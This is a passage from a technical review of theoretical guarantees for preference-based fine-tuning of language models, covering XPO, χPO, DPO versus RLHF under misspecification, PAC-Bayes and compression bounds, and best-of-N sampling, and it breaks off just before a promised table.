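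XPO, a method by Xie and colleagues (2024), applies optimism to online DPO by reversing the sign of the supervised term. In each round, people compare a response from the current policy with one from the reference, and the loss then pushes probability away from typical reference responses while fitting the labels. Huang and colleagues find it surprising that XPO's guarantee holds for general policy classes, since the offline version with the opposite sign requires convexity. The likely reason is that XPO maximises value over both the policy and the reward function. The order of two maximisations doesn't matter, so XPO avoids the change of order that fails offline without convexity.

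XPO's guarantee depends on coverability instead of coverage by the existing data. Coverability is the smallest worst-case coefficient that any single data distribution could achieve across all policies in the class. In the four-response example, uniform data would give every policy a coefficient of at most 4, while the reference policy's coefficient for X is 2n. After T rounds, the shortfall in J_β is of order √(coverability/T), times factors for the size of the class and a factor exponential in the reward range. A poor reference policy therefore doesn't prevent learning. For KL-regularised policies, coverability is at most exp(R/β), because the reference distribution achieves that value. At β = 0.1, this bound is still 22,000.

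Cen and colleagues (2024) use the same change of sign in VPO, which is optimistic online and pessimistic offline. For linear rewards, they prove that the average shortfall per round over T online rounds shrinks like 1/√T. Barla and colleagues point out that the offline guarantee still contains a factor for how well the data cover every policy the learner could output.

Ordinary online DPO and GRPO lack an exploration term of this kind. They collect feedback on responses the current policy generates, which can correct overrated responses but may never reach good ones that the policy almost never generates. But exploration requires people to label responses chosen partly because their quality is uncertain, and many of those will be worse than what the model could already produce.

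## Assumptions and constants: bounds evaluated at realistic scale

The main term of the χPO bound on suboptimality is

V·exp(2R)·√(C·log|Π|/n)

where R is the range of the true reward, V the range of the policy's implicit reward, |Π| the number of policies in the class and n the number of comparisons. Huang and colleagues leave out a constant factor. Even if that factor is 1, the term is enormous for a language model.

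### The size of the model class

Take R = 1, V = 2 and one million comparisons, about eleven times as many as Gao and colleagues used. Models with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each form a class of 2 to the power of 112 billion, so log|Π| is about 7.8 × 10¹⁰. With C = 1, the bound is

2 × 7.4 × √(7.8 × 10¹⁰ / 10⁶) ≈ 4,100

The true loss can't exceed 1. Only the reference policy has C = 1, so the theorem doesn't rule out that training makes the model worse. At the best β, the theorem's other two terms triple the total.

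The bound is large almost entirely because of class size, whose square root contributes a factor of 279,000, compared with 7.4 for exp(2R) and 2 for V. Without that factor, the bound would be 0.015.

| Parameters (16 bits each) | Bound at one million comparisons | Comparisons needed for a bound of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.10 | 970,000 |
| 10,000 | 4.9 | 2.4 billion |
| 1 million | 49 | 240 billion |
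| 7 billion | 4,100 | 1.7 × 10¹⁵ |

With one million comparisons, the bound is below 1 only for classes of at most about 400 parameters. Lower precision helps little, since the bound for the 7-billion-parameter class is still about 1,000 at one bit per parameter.

Bounds for linear rewards seem to be smaller, because they depend on the number of features instead of the number of parameters. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) proves that RLHF's loss with linear rewards is of order √(d/n) for d features and n comparisons, plus a term from the KL penalty. The final layer of a 7- or 8-billion-parameter model is commonly 4,096 wide. With that many features and one million comparisons, √(d/n) is only 0.064.

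However, the full theorem multiplies this by two constants. One is the inverse slope of the Bradley–Terry curve, which is 9.5 if reward differences can reach 2. The other is one over the square root of the smallest variance of the feature differences in any direction. Nika and colleagues limit feature vectors to length 1, so the variances in 4,096 directions add up to at most 4, and this constant is at least 32. Multiplying all three together gives about 20. A regularisation parameter in the theorem can reduce this result, but not below 1.

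### Where the exponential factor comes from

A preference label carries information about a probability, and the learner has to convert that probability into a reward difference z. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the better response wins with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The slope of this curve is

p(1 − p) = 1/(2 + e^z + e^(−z))

so a small error in p becomes an error 1/(p(1 − p)) times as large in z. χPO clips implicit reward differences at 2R, where this multiplier is roughly exp(2R). The theorem allows for the worst multiplier on every pair.

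Rescaling the reward can't remove the factor, because R determines how often people agree. At R = 1, the best possible response beats the worst only 73% of the time. If annotators prefer a correct answer to gibberish 99 times out of 100, R is at least log 99, or 4.6, so exp(2R) is at least 99², or 9,801. With R = 4.6 and V = 2R, the bound for the 7-billion-parameter class is about 25 million, but the quantity it bounds can't exceed 4.6.

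The factor exp(2R) greatly overstates a real difficulty. If n people compare the same two responses and each prefers the first with probability p, the standard error of the estimated reward difference is about 1/√(n·p(1 − p)). For a difference of R, this error grows like exp(R/2), far more slowly than exp(2R).

| Reward difference R | Better response wins | Standard error relative to a tie | exp(2R) |
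|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.1 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 95% | 2.4 | 403 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 6.1 | 22,000 |

Large differences also need less precision. A learner that mistakes a difference of 5 for one of 8 still knows which response is better.

Huang and colleagues call the exponential dependence an intrinsic feature of the Bradley–Terry model and note that all earlier guarantees share it. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) shows that online learning can avoid it, which disproves a conjecture by Xie and colleagues. The paper attributes the factor to the design of earlier online algorithms, not to loose analysis. The two positions are compatible because an online learner can choose to compare good responses with each other, and these close comparisons are informative, whereas a learner with a fixed dataset has to use whatever pairs the dataset contains.

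Online guarantees can have other exponential factors. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) analyses a learner that follows its current best estimate without an exploration bonus. The paper's bound on the total regularised loss over all rounds contains the factor 4η·exp(2η + 1), where η is 1/β. At β = 0.1 the factor is 5.3 × 10¹⁰, so the bound on the average loss per round stays above 1 for at least 53 billion rounds. Most of the exponent presumably reflects poor coverage, since KL-regularised policies can raise a response's probability by a factor of up to exp(1/β).

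### When no single reward explains the labels

The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that one reward function explains everyone's choices. If no single function does, more data won't fix the problem, because the estimated reward may not match anyone's preferences.

Suppose response A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time. If the dataset compares only A with B and B with C, a Bradley–Terry model fits it perfectly. It gives A a reward 4.4 higher than C's and predicts that A beats C 98.8% of the time, when A actually wins 10% of the time. Leaving out a different pair would give a different response the highest reward. With equal numbers of all three comparisons, the model gives all three responses the same reward and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair.

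Annotators' combined preferences can be circular even when each annotator is consistent. If a third of annotators rank three responses A > B > C, a third rank them B > C > A, and a third rank them C > A > B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

Differences in preference strength cause a subtler problem. Suppose 60% of annotators have a reward 3 higher for A than for B, and 40% have a reward 6 higher for B. The average reward is 0.6 higher for B, but A wins 57% of the pooled comparisons, so the fitted reward is higher for A. The second group's preference is twice as strong, but this barely affects the labels, because annotators with a reward difference of 3 already choose their preferred response 95% of the time. A policy with zero suboptimality under the fitted reward would therefore return A, the response with the lower average reward.

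Huang and colleagues' second algorithm, an iterative form of χPO, learns a preference function instead of assuming a single reward, and trains the policy against itself. The guarantee bounds how much any other policy in the class can beat the trained policy by. This bound is proportional to log|Π|/√n, with no square root on log|Π|. For the 7-billion-parameter class and one million comparisons, it is at least 78 million, on a scale that ends at 2.

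### Misspecified reward and policy classes

The χPO theorem assumes realizability, meaning that the policy class contains the best policy under the combined penalty. Nobody can check this for a neural network, and changing β changes the policy that the class has to contain.

The limit V on implicit rewards is easier to enforce, because developers can measure these rewards and clip them. But V = 2 describes a policy that has hardly changed. At β = 0.05, it allows a response to become at most about 37 times as likely if another response's probability stays the same. In a policy at 10 nats, a response has typically become 22,000 times as likely, which gives it an implicit reward of about 1,100.

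The effect of misspecification depends on where it occurs. Nika and colleagues study a true reward that differs by up to ε_app from the best linear one. RLHF then has an additional error of up to 2ε_app that more data cannot remove. DPO's additional error has the same upper bound, but it can also shrink as β falls, because DPO never fits a reward in the linear class. This result favours DPO partly because it assumes that the policy class still contains the regularised optimum.

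Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare the two methods in all four combinations. They assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and measure performance as true reward minus the KL penalty.

| Reward class contains the true reward | Policy class contains the optimum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO both reach the optimum |
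| Yes | No | RLHF is at least as good and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good and sometimes better |
| No | No | Either can win, unless the classes are equivalent |

If the reward and policy classes are both misspecified but equivalent to each other, RLHF and offline DPO perform equally well, and online DPO can outperform both. If only the policy class is misspecified, in some cases online DPO can't match RLHF.

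Shi and colleagues argue that language models are more likely to have a misspecified policy class than a misspecified reward class, because a simple reward can require a complicated policy. A reward model scores a finished response, but a policy must choose the first token before the rest exists, so the probability of that token has to reflect the value of everything that might follow.

A two-token task illustrates the effect on data requirements. The reward for the first token depends on only k of d features, and a reward learner that exploits this can reach an error of order √(k·log(d)/n). DPO mixes the expected value of the second token into the first token's parameters, which then depend on many features, so its error is at least of order d/n. With k = 10, d = 4,096 and 1,000 comparisons, these expressions are 0.29 and 4.1. They are equal at about 200,000 comparisons, and beyond that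 the two bounds no longer show an advantage for the reward learner. A less practical estimator, with an error of order k·log(d)/n, would keep its advantage at any n.

In a test with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model and 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, a separately trained reward model was more accurate than DPO's implicit reward when data were scarce.

### A lower DPO loss and a worse policy

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, give an example in which DPO minimises its loss perfectly and still makes the best response less likely. With rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the three responses are A, worth 0.5, B, worth 1, and C, worth 0. The policy has a single parameter θ, and the three probabilities are proportional to

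e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1

Training starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely. The policy can make B more likely only by making A less likely.

Suppose almost all the comparisons are between A and C. A wins 62% of them. The implicit reward difference between A and C is βθ, so DPO matches the labels by setting βθ = 0.5. At β = 0.5, this gives θ = 1:

| Response | True reward | Probability before | Probability after |
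|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 33% | 67% |
| B | 1 | 33% | 9% |
| C | 0 | 33% | 24% |

The loss has fallen from 0.693 to its minimum of 0.663, while the average true reward has fallen from 0.50 to 0.42. RLHF with an accurate reward model would have made B more likely. The reference policy gives every response a probability of one third, and the result holds with unlimited labels, so neither poor coverage nor a shortage of data explains the drop in reward.

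The example depends on which pairs people compare. If comparisons of A with B and of B with C are equally common, DPO moves in the wrong direction only when comparisons of A with C are at least 3.9 times as common as either. If the reference policy generates the pairs, all three kinds are equally common, and DPO sets θ to about −0.24/β. For large β, this is close to the RLHF optimum of −0.25/β. Misspecification is therefore a greater concern for datasets that contain other models' responses or that developers have filtered heavily.

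Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, gives each labelled response an adjustable offset to account for the part of the reward that the policy can't represent. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. The gain is consistent with their diagnosis, but the offsets could also help in other ways, such as by compensating for noisy labels.

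Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, describe a failure that can occur without misspecification. Suppose the reference policy makes the worse of two responses 20 times as likely as the better one, their rewards differ by 0.2, and β is 0.1. The optimal regularised policy multiplies the odds of the better response by exp(0.2/0.1), or 7.4, so the worse response is still 2.7 times as likely. DPO can fully minimise its loss and end with the same odds.

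DPO and RLHF reach the same policy in the example, so it doesn't support Yang and colleagues' conclusion that the two methods are equivalent only if the optimal policy makes the preferred response more likely in every pair. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF's optimum also favours the wrong response here, and call it the optimal tradeoff between reward and KL. DPO's derivation substitutes the formula for that optimum into the Bradley–Terry model, and the substitution is valid whichever response the optimum favours.

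Their condition is also a poor requirement for language models. A typical 100-token response might have a reference probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰ and a 200-token response e⁻²⁰⁰. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy changes the log-ratio of these two probabilities by at most 10. So a good long answer will usually remain less likely than a particular bad short one, even if the policy's average response is excellent.

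The proposed alternative, CPO, adds a margin to the DPO loss so that the preferred response must become more likely. The margin is inversely proportional to the responses' reference probabilities. A setting that gives a margin of 1 for a pair of 100-token responses would give about e¹⁰⁰ for a pair of 200-token responses, which makes the theorem hard to apply literally. In experiments with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CPO had a win rate of 32.6% on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard, compared with 28.9% for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rates were 26.6% for CPO and 25.1% for DPO.

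### Vacuous bounds as guides

Defenders of these theorems can fairly reply that counting parameters is a crude way to measure a model class, because many parameter settings produce nearly the same behaviour and training reaches only a small share of them. At C = 1, the figure of 4,100 is effectively a limit on reward error. Reward models' accuracy suggests an actual error of 0.1 to 0.2, so the theorem overstates the error at least 20,000-fold. Bounds based on how far a trained model can be compressed avoid counting every parameter.

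A second defence is that a bound can be far too large and still rank algorithms correctly. Two algorithms that use the same model and data have the same class-size factor, so it cancels in a comparison of their bounds. For χPO and a method without pessimism, the main remaining difference is whether the data must cover one policy or all of them. χPO beat DPO on Reddit summaries, as predicted, but it was also more strongly regularised, so the results don't isolate the benefit of a better penalty.

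Upper bounds alone also cannot rank algorithms, because the one with the larger bound may still perform better. Showing that it performs worse requires a lower bound on its loss. Huang and colleagues prove such a bound for DPO, but only for specially constructed problems.

Nika and colleagues give lower bounds for linear rewards. They infer from their rates that RLHF has the smaller loss when there are fewer comparisons (n) than features (d), which they consider the usual case for language models. They also infer that DPO can have the smaller loss when there are many more comparisons than features. But when n is less than d, √(d/n) is above 1, so rates derived for small errors are a weak basis for choosing between the methods. Nika and colleagues' misspecification result favours DPO, while Shi and colleagues' two-token task favours RLHF, so either outcome is consistent with the theory unless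 we know in advance which assumption fails.

The χPO bound ranks models of different sizes in the wrong order. It grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so it is 2.6 times as large for a 7-billion-parameter model as for a 1-billion-parameter one. But in Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger reward models overoptimised less, and in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, the largest policy degraded least. The theorem assumes that the policy class already contains the right policy, so the bound doesn't account for the main advantage of a larger model, which is that it can represent a better policy.

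The best evidence for using theory as a guide comes from experiments that change one assumption at a time. Shi and colleagues did this with GPT-2, using an existing reward model as the ground truth. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better with the weak policy and online DPO did better with the weak reward model, consistent with their theory. When both were weak, one method still had an advantage, which they attributed afterwards to the reward model being too weak.

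They also multiplied the true reward by 0.4, 1 and 4, and reinforcement learning's advantage over online DPO grew with the scale. This agrees with their theorem on online DPO, in which the error term grows as the Bradley–Terry curve flattens. An exponential factor can therefore predict the direction of an effect even when its numerical value is useless.

Stronger support would come from testing predictions that are made in advance and differ between algorithms. For example, increasing the dataset from 5,000 to 80,000 comparisons should reduce χPO's best β by 75%, but DPO's by only 25% if it has to follow 1/log n, as in Huang and colleagues' four-response example. Researchers could test this by sweeping β for both methods at several dataset sizes and measuring gold reward.

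A fair test of rankings would also require tuning each method separately and comparing many pairs of algorithms, including some that the theory predicts will reverse in rank as the data grow. It would need a simple baseline, such as predicting that the method with the lower final KL does better. If that baseline were right as often as the theory, developers could use it instead, since they already measure KL.

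## Generalisation from training prompts to new prompts

A policy can do better on the prompts used to train or select it than on the prompts it receives later. This generalisation gap would exist even with a perfect reward model. Bounds based on the total number of parameters, such as χPO's, are in the thousands for large models. Researchers have obtained much smaller bounds by counting only the information that training adds to a model.

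### PAC-Bayes bounds

Take a policy that someone chose before looking at the prompts, and suppose its score on each prompt lies between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its average over n independent prompts is too high by more than t:

P(sample average − true average > t) ≤ exp(−2nt²)

The inequality doesn't apply to a policy trained on those same prompts, because training favours policies that happen to do well on them. With many candidates, some will do well by luck. One can allow for this by dividing up the permitted failure probability δ in advance. Give each possible policy h a weight P(h), with all the weights adding up to at most 1, and let the inequality fail for h with probability δ·P(h). The chance that it fails for any policy is then at most δ. Setting exp(−2nt²) equal to δ·P(h) and solving for t gives a bound that holds for every policy at once, including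 the one that training picks:

sample average − true average ≤ √((log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ))/(2n))

Statisticians call the weights a prior, though they needn't reflect anyone's beliefs and only have to be independent of the prompts. A common choice gives more weight to policies with short descriptions. If a code chosen in advance describes h in b bits, P(h) can be 2^(−b), which makes log(1/P(h)) about 0.69b. With 10,000 prompts, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence requires a description of at most 284 bits, which is less than the size of eighteen 16-bit parameters.

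PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extends the argument to a random choice of model, such as trained parameters with noise added. If Q is the distribution of that choice, KL(Q‖P) takes the place of log(1/P(h)), and a typical bound on the average gap is

√((KL(Q‖P) + log(n/δ))/(2n))

This KL divergence compares distributions over models, not over responses. It can be small when performance doesn't depend on exact parameter values, because Q can then spread over many of the models to which P assigns probability.

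### Sampling, reward-shift and clipping errors

Tang and colleagues apply these tools to RLHF. Developers estimate the training objective by sampling K responses to each of n prompts and averaging proxy reward minus β·ℓ, where ℓ is the log-ratio log(π/π_ref) of a response. They often clip ℓ to the range from −τ to τ so that a few extreme responses don't dominate the average. The true objective uses the true reward and the unclipped penalty. For a policy chosen independently of the prompts, the estimate differs from the true objective by at most the sum of three errors, with probability at least 1 − δ:

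| Error | Bound | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | (1 + 2βτ)·(√(log(4/δ)/(2n)) + √(log(4/δ)/(2nK))) | Finite numbers of prompts and responses |
| Reward shift | √C·ε | Reward errors on the new policy's responses |
| Clipping | β times the average amount by which the size of ℓ exceeds τ | A penalty that ignores extreme log-ratios |

The factor 1 + 2βτ is the width of the range of reward minus clipped penalty. With 10,000 prompts, one response each, β = 0.05, τ = 10 and 95% confidence, this factor is 2 and each square root is 0.0148, so the sampling error is at most 0.06. This bound is looser than necessary, because with one response per prompt the prompt–response pairs are independent draws, and a single application of Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.027.

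Developers usually compare several checkpoints on the same prompts and keep the best. With a uniform prior over 100 checkpoints, KL(Q‖P) is log 100, or 4.6, and the sampling bound rises to 0.09. Both the earlier bound and this one are informative because the clipped objective has a range of 2.

The other two errors depend on how far the policy has moved. If log-ratios are roughly normal and ε is 0.1, the same settings give:

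| KL from the reference (nats) | Sampling | Clipping | Reward shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 0.06 | below 0.001 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 2,200 |
| 50 | 0.06 | 2.0 | 5 × 10²⁰ |

The reward-shift error is the coverage bound from earlier, and developers can't measure its inputs. Without that term, the figure of 0.06 means only that the average of the proxy objective on 10,000 prompts is close to its average over all prompts from the same source. In an overoptimised run, both averages would be equally inflated.

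Tang and colleagues also derive advice from the terms that developers can estimate. A higher clipping threshold increases the sampling error and reduces the clipping error. In the example, the sum of the two errors is smallest when about 6% of responses exceed the threshold. For a policy at 10 nats, that means raising the threshold τ from 10 to about 17, which lowers the sum from 0.15 to 0.09. Someone interested only in average reward could leave the penalty out of the evaluation, which removes the clipping error and halves the sampling error.

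For a fixed number of responses, the bound is tightest when they are spread over as many different prompts as possible. Ten responses to each of 1,000 prompts would give a sampling error of 0.12, twice the figure for 10,000 prompts with one response each. Extra responses per prompt become worthwhile if processing a new prompt takes many more resources than generating a response. If it takes eight times as many, four responses per prompt is best.

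All these figures apply to evaluation prompts not used in training. For the training prompts, the prior has to cover every policy that training could produce. With a uniform prior over all values of 7 billion 16-bit parameters, the sampling bound is about 7,900. Tang and colleagues also model the end of training as random motion around a local optimum, which makes Q a normal distribution. But KL(Q‖P) then sums contributions from every parameter, and even a thousandth of a nat per parameter gives a bound of about 75.

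### Compressed language models

A small bound computed from training data therefore requires a trained model with a very short description. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024) used short descriptions to obtain the first informative bounds for language models, for pretraining on web documents. Their method, SubLoRA, starts from random weights and allows only changes that a short vector can specify. It uses a fixed random projection to expand this vector into low-rank matrices and adds them to the starting weights. The researchers then rounded the vector's entries to a few levels, compressed the result and counted the bits.

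The theory requires independent samples and a bounded loss. Neighbouring tokens are related, so Lotfi and colleagues treat whole documents as the samples. They bound the model's log-loss by mixing its predictions with a small amount of uniform guessing.

For a model with 124 million parameters, the same architecture as the smallest GPT-2, they report the following, where lower is better:

| Training method | Bound (bits per token) | Measured on validation data |
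|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA | 12.12 | 10.53 |
| Low-rank matrices only | 13.09 | 11.21 |
| Random projection only | 14.59 | 13.85 |
| Ordinary training | 70.76 | 4.35 |

All three compressed models have informative bounds, because each bound is below the 15.62 that uniform guessing over the vocabulary would score. The ordinary model predicts text far better than any of them but has a vacuous bound. The SubLoRA bound on next-token errors is 96.4%, which guarantees that the model predicts at least 3.6% of tokens correctly in new documents. The SubLoRA model often generated ungrammatical text.

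Unlike the χPO bound, these bounds do not get steadily worse as models grow. The bound on bits per token was slightly lower for each of four larger models, with up to 849 million parameters, ranging from 11.95 to 12.10. Their bounds on next-token errors showed no consistent improvement. Lotfi and colleagues tuned the larger models less, so better bounds may be possible.

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) attributes much of the looseness of document-level bounds to the limited number of documents. It uses individual tokens as data points instead and reports informative bounds for models with up to 70 billion parameters.

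The result closest to preference-based fine-tuning is in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, by Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026). They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and coding. The base model is fixed before training, so only the changes made by fine-tuning need to be described.

A fine-tuned model samples its responses, so its score on a prompt is random. Zhu, Alur and Kang separate this randomness from the model. Adding independent noise from a Gumbel distribution to each token's log-probability, and choosing the token with the highest total, reproduces the usual sampling probabilities. Given the noise, the prompt and model fully determine the response. The weighting argument then works as before, and with K responses per prompt and a description of b bits, true accuracy is below measured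 accuracy by at most

(1 + 1/√K)·√((0.69b + 2·log b + log(2/δ))/(2n))

The term 2·log b covers the cost of marking where the description ends.

The bound doesn't depend on how developers found the model, so Zhu, Alur and Kang can use a large adapter to train a small one. They train the large adapter with reinforcement learning, then train a much smaller adapter to imitate it, using the small model's own samples, and round the small adapter's parameters to five levels. The small adapter kept 84–97% of the large one's performance, and its description was on average 14,796 times shorter.

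In four domains, the guaranteed accuracy was 6–11 points below the small model's measured accuracy and 9–51 points above the base model's. This guarantee therefore proves that fine-tuning improved performance on new problems from the same source. Training the small adapter directly with reinforcement learning lowered the guarantee by 15% on average. Ordinary low-rank adapters on the 4-billion-parameter model gave only vacuous bounds.

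The amount of training data was essential. Three of the domains had about 440,000 to 505,000 problems, and description length accounted for 7–8 points of the gap, which implies a description of roughly 6,000 to 9,000 bits, or about a kilobyte. A one-kilobyte description would add about 18 points to the gap with 90,000 prompts, and about 53 with 10,000.

A held-out test set gives a tighter guarantee with far less effort. Zhu, Alur and Kang prove that the bound no longer depends on description length when the model is independent of the evaluation prompts. Testing on 4,096 new prompts with 64 responses each would leave a gap of only 2.4 points. The compression bound is more interesting as an explanation, since it shows that about a kilobyte of learned changes can account for most of the improvement.

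Verifiable rewards also remove the main difficulty of RLHF, because the program's verdict is treated as the true reward. For a policy trained against a reward model, the same method would give a guarantee only about proxy reward, and the reward-shift error would remain.

### Optimised prompts

Developers can also improve a model's output by searching for a better instruction instead of changing the model's parameters. An instruction has a much shorter description than an adapter, especially if a second language model supplies the prior P. In that case, log(1/P(h)) is the negative log-probability that the second model assigns to the instruction's text.

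Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, tested this approach on a hate-speech dataset with Gemini 2.0 Flash, using 150 to 300 examples. Their search minimised an upper limit on the error rate. They also made the prior more informative by telling the language model that the text to follow would be a prompt for classifying hate speech. The table converts their log-probabilities to bits and uses the bounds they recalculated for equal numbers of examples:

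| Instruction | Description (bits) | Training error | Test error | Bound on error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is this hate speech?" (informative prior) | 25 | 13.1% | 11.2% | 46.8% |
| "Is this message hateful or discriminatory?" (empty prior) | 64 | 13.3% | 14.9% | 73.4% |
| A long definition, optimised for accuracy alone (informative prior) | 120 | 8.7% | 14.1% | 95.3% |

The long definition had the lowest training error but did worse than the shortest instruction on test data. This is consistent with overfitting, although the confidence intervals for the test errors overlap. The best bound is just below 50%, the error rate of random guessing, and Madras and colleagues accept that it may be too high to be useful. By comparison, 160 fresh examples with an error rate of 11.2% would give an upper limit of about 20% at the same 90% confidence.

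Bounds are much tighter when there is more data. Madras and colleagues describe earlier work by Akinwande and colleagues (2023), whose bounds for image-classification prompts were often within a few percentage points of the test error.

### Algorithmic stability

Another approach bounds how much any one training prompt can affect the result, without needing to describe the model. A training algorithm is uniformly stable with coefficient s if replacing one training prompt changes the trained policy's score on any prompt by at most s.

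This limits the gap because replacing a training prompt x with a fresh one before training would change the policy's score on x by at most s. The resulting policy was not trained on x, so its score on x is a score on a new prompt. Averaging over all the training prompts shows that the expected gap is at most s.

A policy that memorised perfect answers to its training prompts and gave answers worth 0.5 to all others would have s = 0.5 no matter how much data it had. An algorithm that averages evidence over n prompts can have s of order 1/n.

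Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, use stability to bound the shortfall in KL-penalised true reward. They assume that the reward is linear in known features φ, with a true parameter vector θ*, and that the policy has the matching form, proportional to π_ref·exp(θ·φ). They also assume "feature coverage", which means that any response's feature vector lies almost entirely within the directions in which features vary on the training prompts, with a remainder that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. The bound is then of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors.

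The result also covers policies that gradient methods have only partly optimised. After T steps, gradient ascent adds an error of order T^(−1/4), and the stochastic version adds one of order T^(−1/8). Reducing these errors to 1/√n takes n² and n⁴ steps respectively, or 10⁸ and 10¹⁶ for 10,000 prompts. Longer training helps here because every point where the gradient vanishes has the same value on the training objective, whereas in many analyses of this kind it makes an algorithm less stable.

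The constant in Li and colleagues' bound depends on the smallest positive variance of the features in any direction. If features have limited length and vary in k directions, this variance is at most proportional to 1/k, so the bound still depends on the number of directions, although they describe it as dimension-free. With rewards between 0 and 1, β = 0.1 and 10,000 prompts, their bound on s is at least 0.33 for one direction and at least 21 for 4,096. The final bound multiplies s by about 28 at 95% confidence. In simulations with 24 and 32 features, the shortfall shrank like 1/√n, which supports the bound's rate but not its constant.

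The more serious limitation is that the learner has access to the true reward. In this setting, the gradient of the training objective is

V(θ)·(θ* − θ)

where V(θ) is the average covariance of the features over the training prompts. The gradient is zero at θ* for every possible training set, so no prompt ever pulls the policy towards a wrong answer. Training can go wrong only in feature directions that the prompts leave out. If no directions are missing, the learner recovers θ* exactly. There is no proxy reward to exploit, so the theorem can't limit or predict overoptimisation.

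### Bounds for DPO and reward models

For DPO, the generalisation question is how often the implicit reward ranks a new pair of responses correctly. *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO* (Im and Li, 2024) analyses this for a model that answers yes or no when asked whether it would make a given statement. In the model's internal representation, statements that express a trait such as risk aversion form one cluster, and statements that express the opposite trait form another. The analysis assumes K such pairs of normally distributed clusters, Q training examples per cluster and single-token responses.

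Im and Li follow the reward margin, the difference in implicit reward between the preferred and rejected answers, over a limited period of training. They prove that every training example soon has a positive margin. A new example from the same clusters has similar features, so its margin grows in a similar way. In its simplified form, their limit on the error rate for new examples is

2KQ²·exp(−Q^(1/4)/6)

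Im and Li's persona dataset has 500 statements on each side of a trait. With K = 1 and Q = 500, the expression is about 227,000. It falls below 1 only once Q reaches around 5.6 billion. They also give a tighter version in an appendix.

The theorem's conditions become harder to meet as Q grows, because the standard deviation within a cluster must be at most 1/(4√Q) of the distance from the cluster's centre to the midpoint of the pair. At 5.6 billion examples, that fraction is about three millionths, and collecting more data doesn't make real clusters tighter. The theory's qualitative predictions have better experimental support. When Im and Li fine-tuned all the parameters of a Llama 2 model on 1 to 16 traits, margins on both training and test statements grew more slowly when there were more traits.

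Nika and colleagues instead bound the suboptimality of DPO with linear rewards. The main statistical term in their bound is of order d/(βn). With d = 4,096 features, n = 90,000 comparisons and β = 0.1, d/(βn) is 0.46. This value alone does not bound the suboptimality, because the full bound also includes a constant that depends on the data and a separate gap term.

For reward models, *VRM* (2026) derives a PAC-Bayes bound on the share of pairs that the model ranks wrongly. The model first infers hidden variables that represent how a person might weigh a response, and the bound's KL term measures how much information those variables carry. The paper argues that this gives a tighter bound than scoring the text directly. This argument concerns the form of the bound, and a tighter upper bound would not by itself show that the model makes fewer errors.

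Nobody appears to have evaluated a published bound for DPO or a reward model on preference data and found it informative. This may reflect a lack of effort more than a lack of theory, because ranking errors lie between 0 and 1 and the compression argument applies to them directly. Suppose a reward model with a one-kilobyte adapter misranked 20% of 90,000 training comparisons, each with a different prompt. Its error rate on new comparisons would then be at most about 38%, which is better than chance. Nobody seems to have tested whether such a small adapter can achieve a 20% training error.

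A held-out set would again give a better guarantee. Gao and colleagues kept about 10,000 comparisons for validation. If nobody had used them to choose between models, we could say with 95% confidence that the reward model's true error rate is at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured one. This guarantee would cover new pairs of responses from the policy that produced the data, but not responses from a policy trained against the reward model.

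## Best-of-N sampling and bounds whose inputs can be measured

Best-of-N draws every candidate from the reference policy, and N limits how far the output distribution can move from that policy. This makes best-of-N easier to bound than a trained policy, and developers have a better chance of measuring the inputs the bound requires.

### The best number of samples

Huang and colleagues bound the suboptimality of best-of-N relative to any comparison policy π* with coverage coefficient C. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and N is at least of order C·log(1/ε). Then, up to a constant factor,

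J(π*) − J(best-of-N) ≲ C·log(1/ε)/N + √N·ε

The proof compares best-of-N with a hypothetical procedure that uses π* to approximate sampling from it, given the same N samples. This procedure accepts each sample with probability proportional to the ratio π*/π_ref, capped at M. The cap affects only responses with ratios above M, which have total probability at most C/M under π*. If M is somewhat smaller than N, the procedure almost always accepts at least one sample. Best-of-N picks the sample with the highest proxy reward, so its proxy reward is at least as high as the hypothetical procedure's.

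The remaining loss comes from reward errors. The change-of-measure inequality limits this loss to a multiple of √C·ε for the imitator and √N·ε for best-of-N. The second limit holds because best-of-N can't make any response more than N times as likely.

The bound is smallest at N = (2C·log(1/ε)/ε)^(2/3). The table uses C = 10, roughly the coverage of best-of-20 with the true reward. The last column uses the explicit constants in the proof, which make the best N larger.

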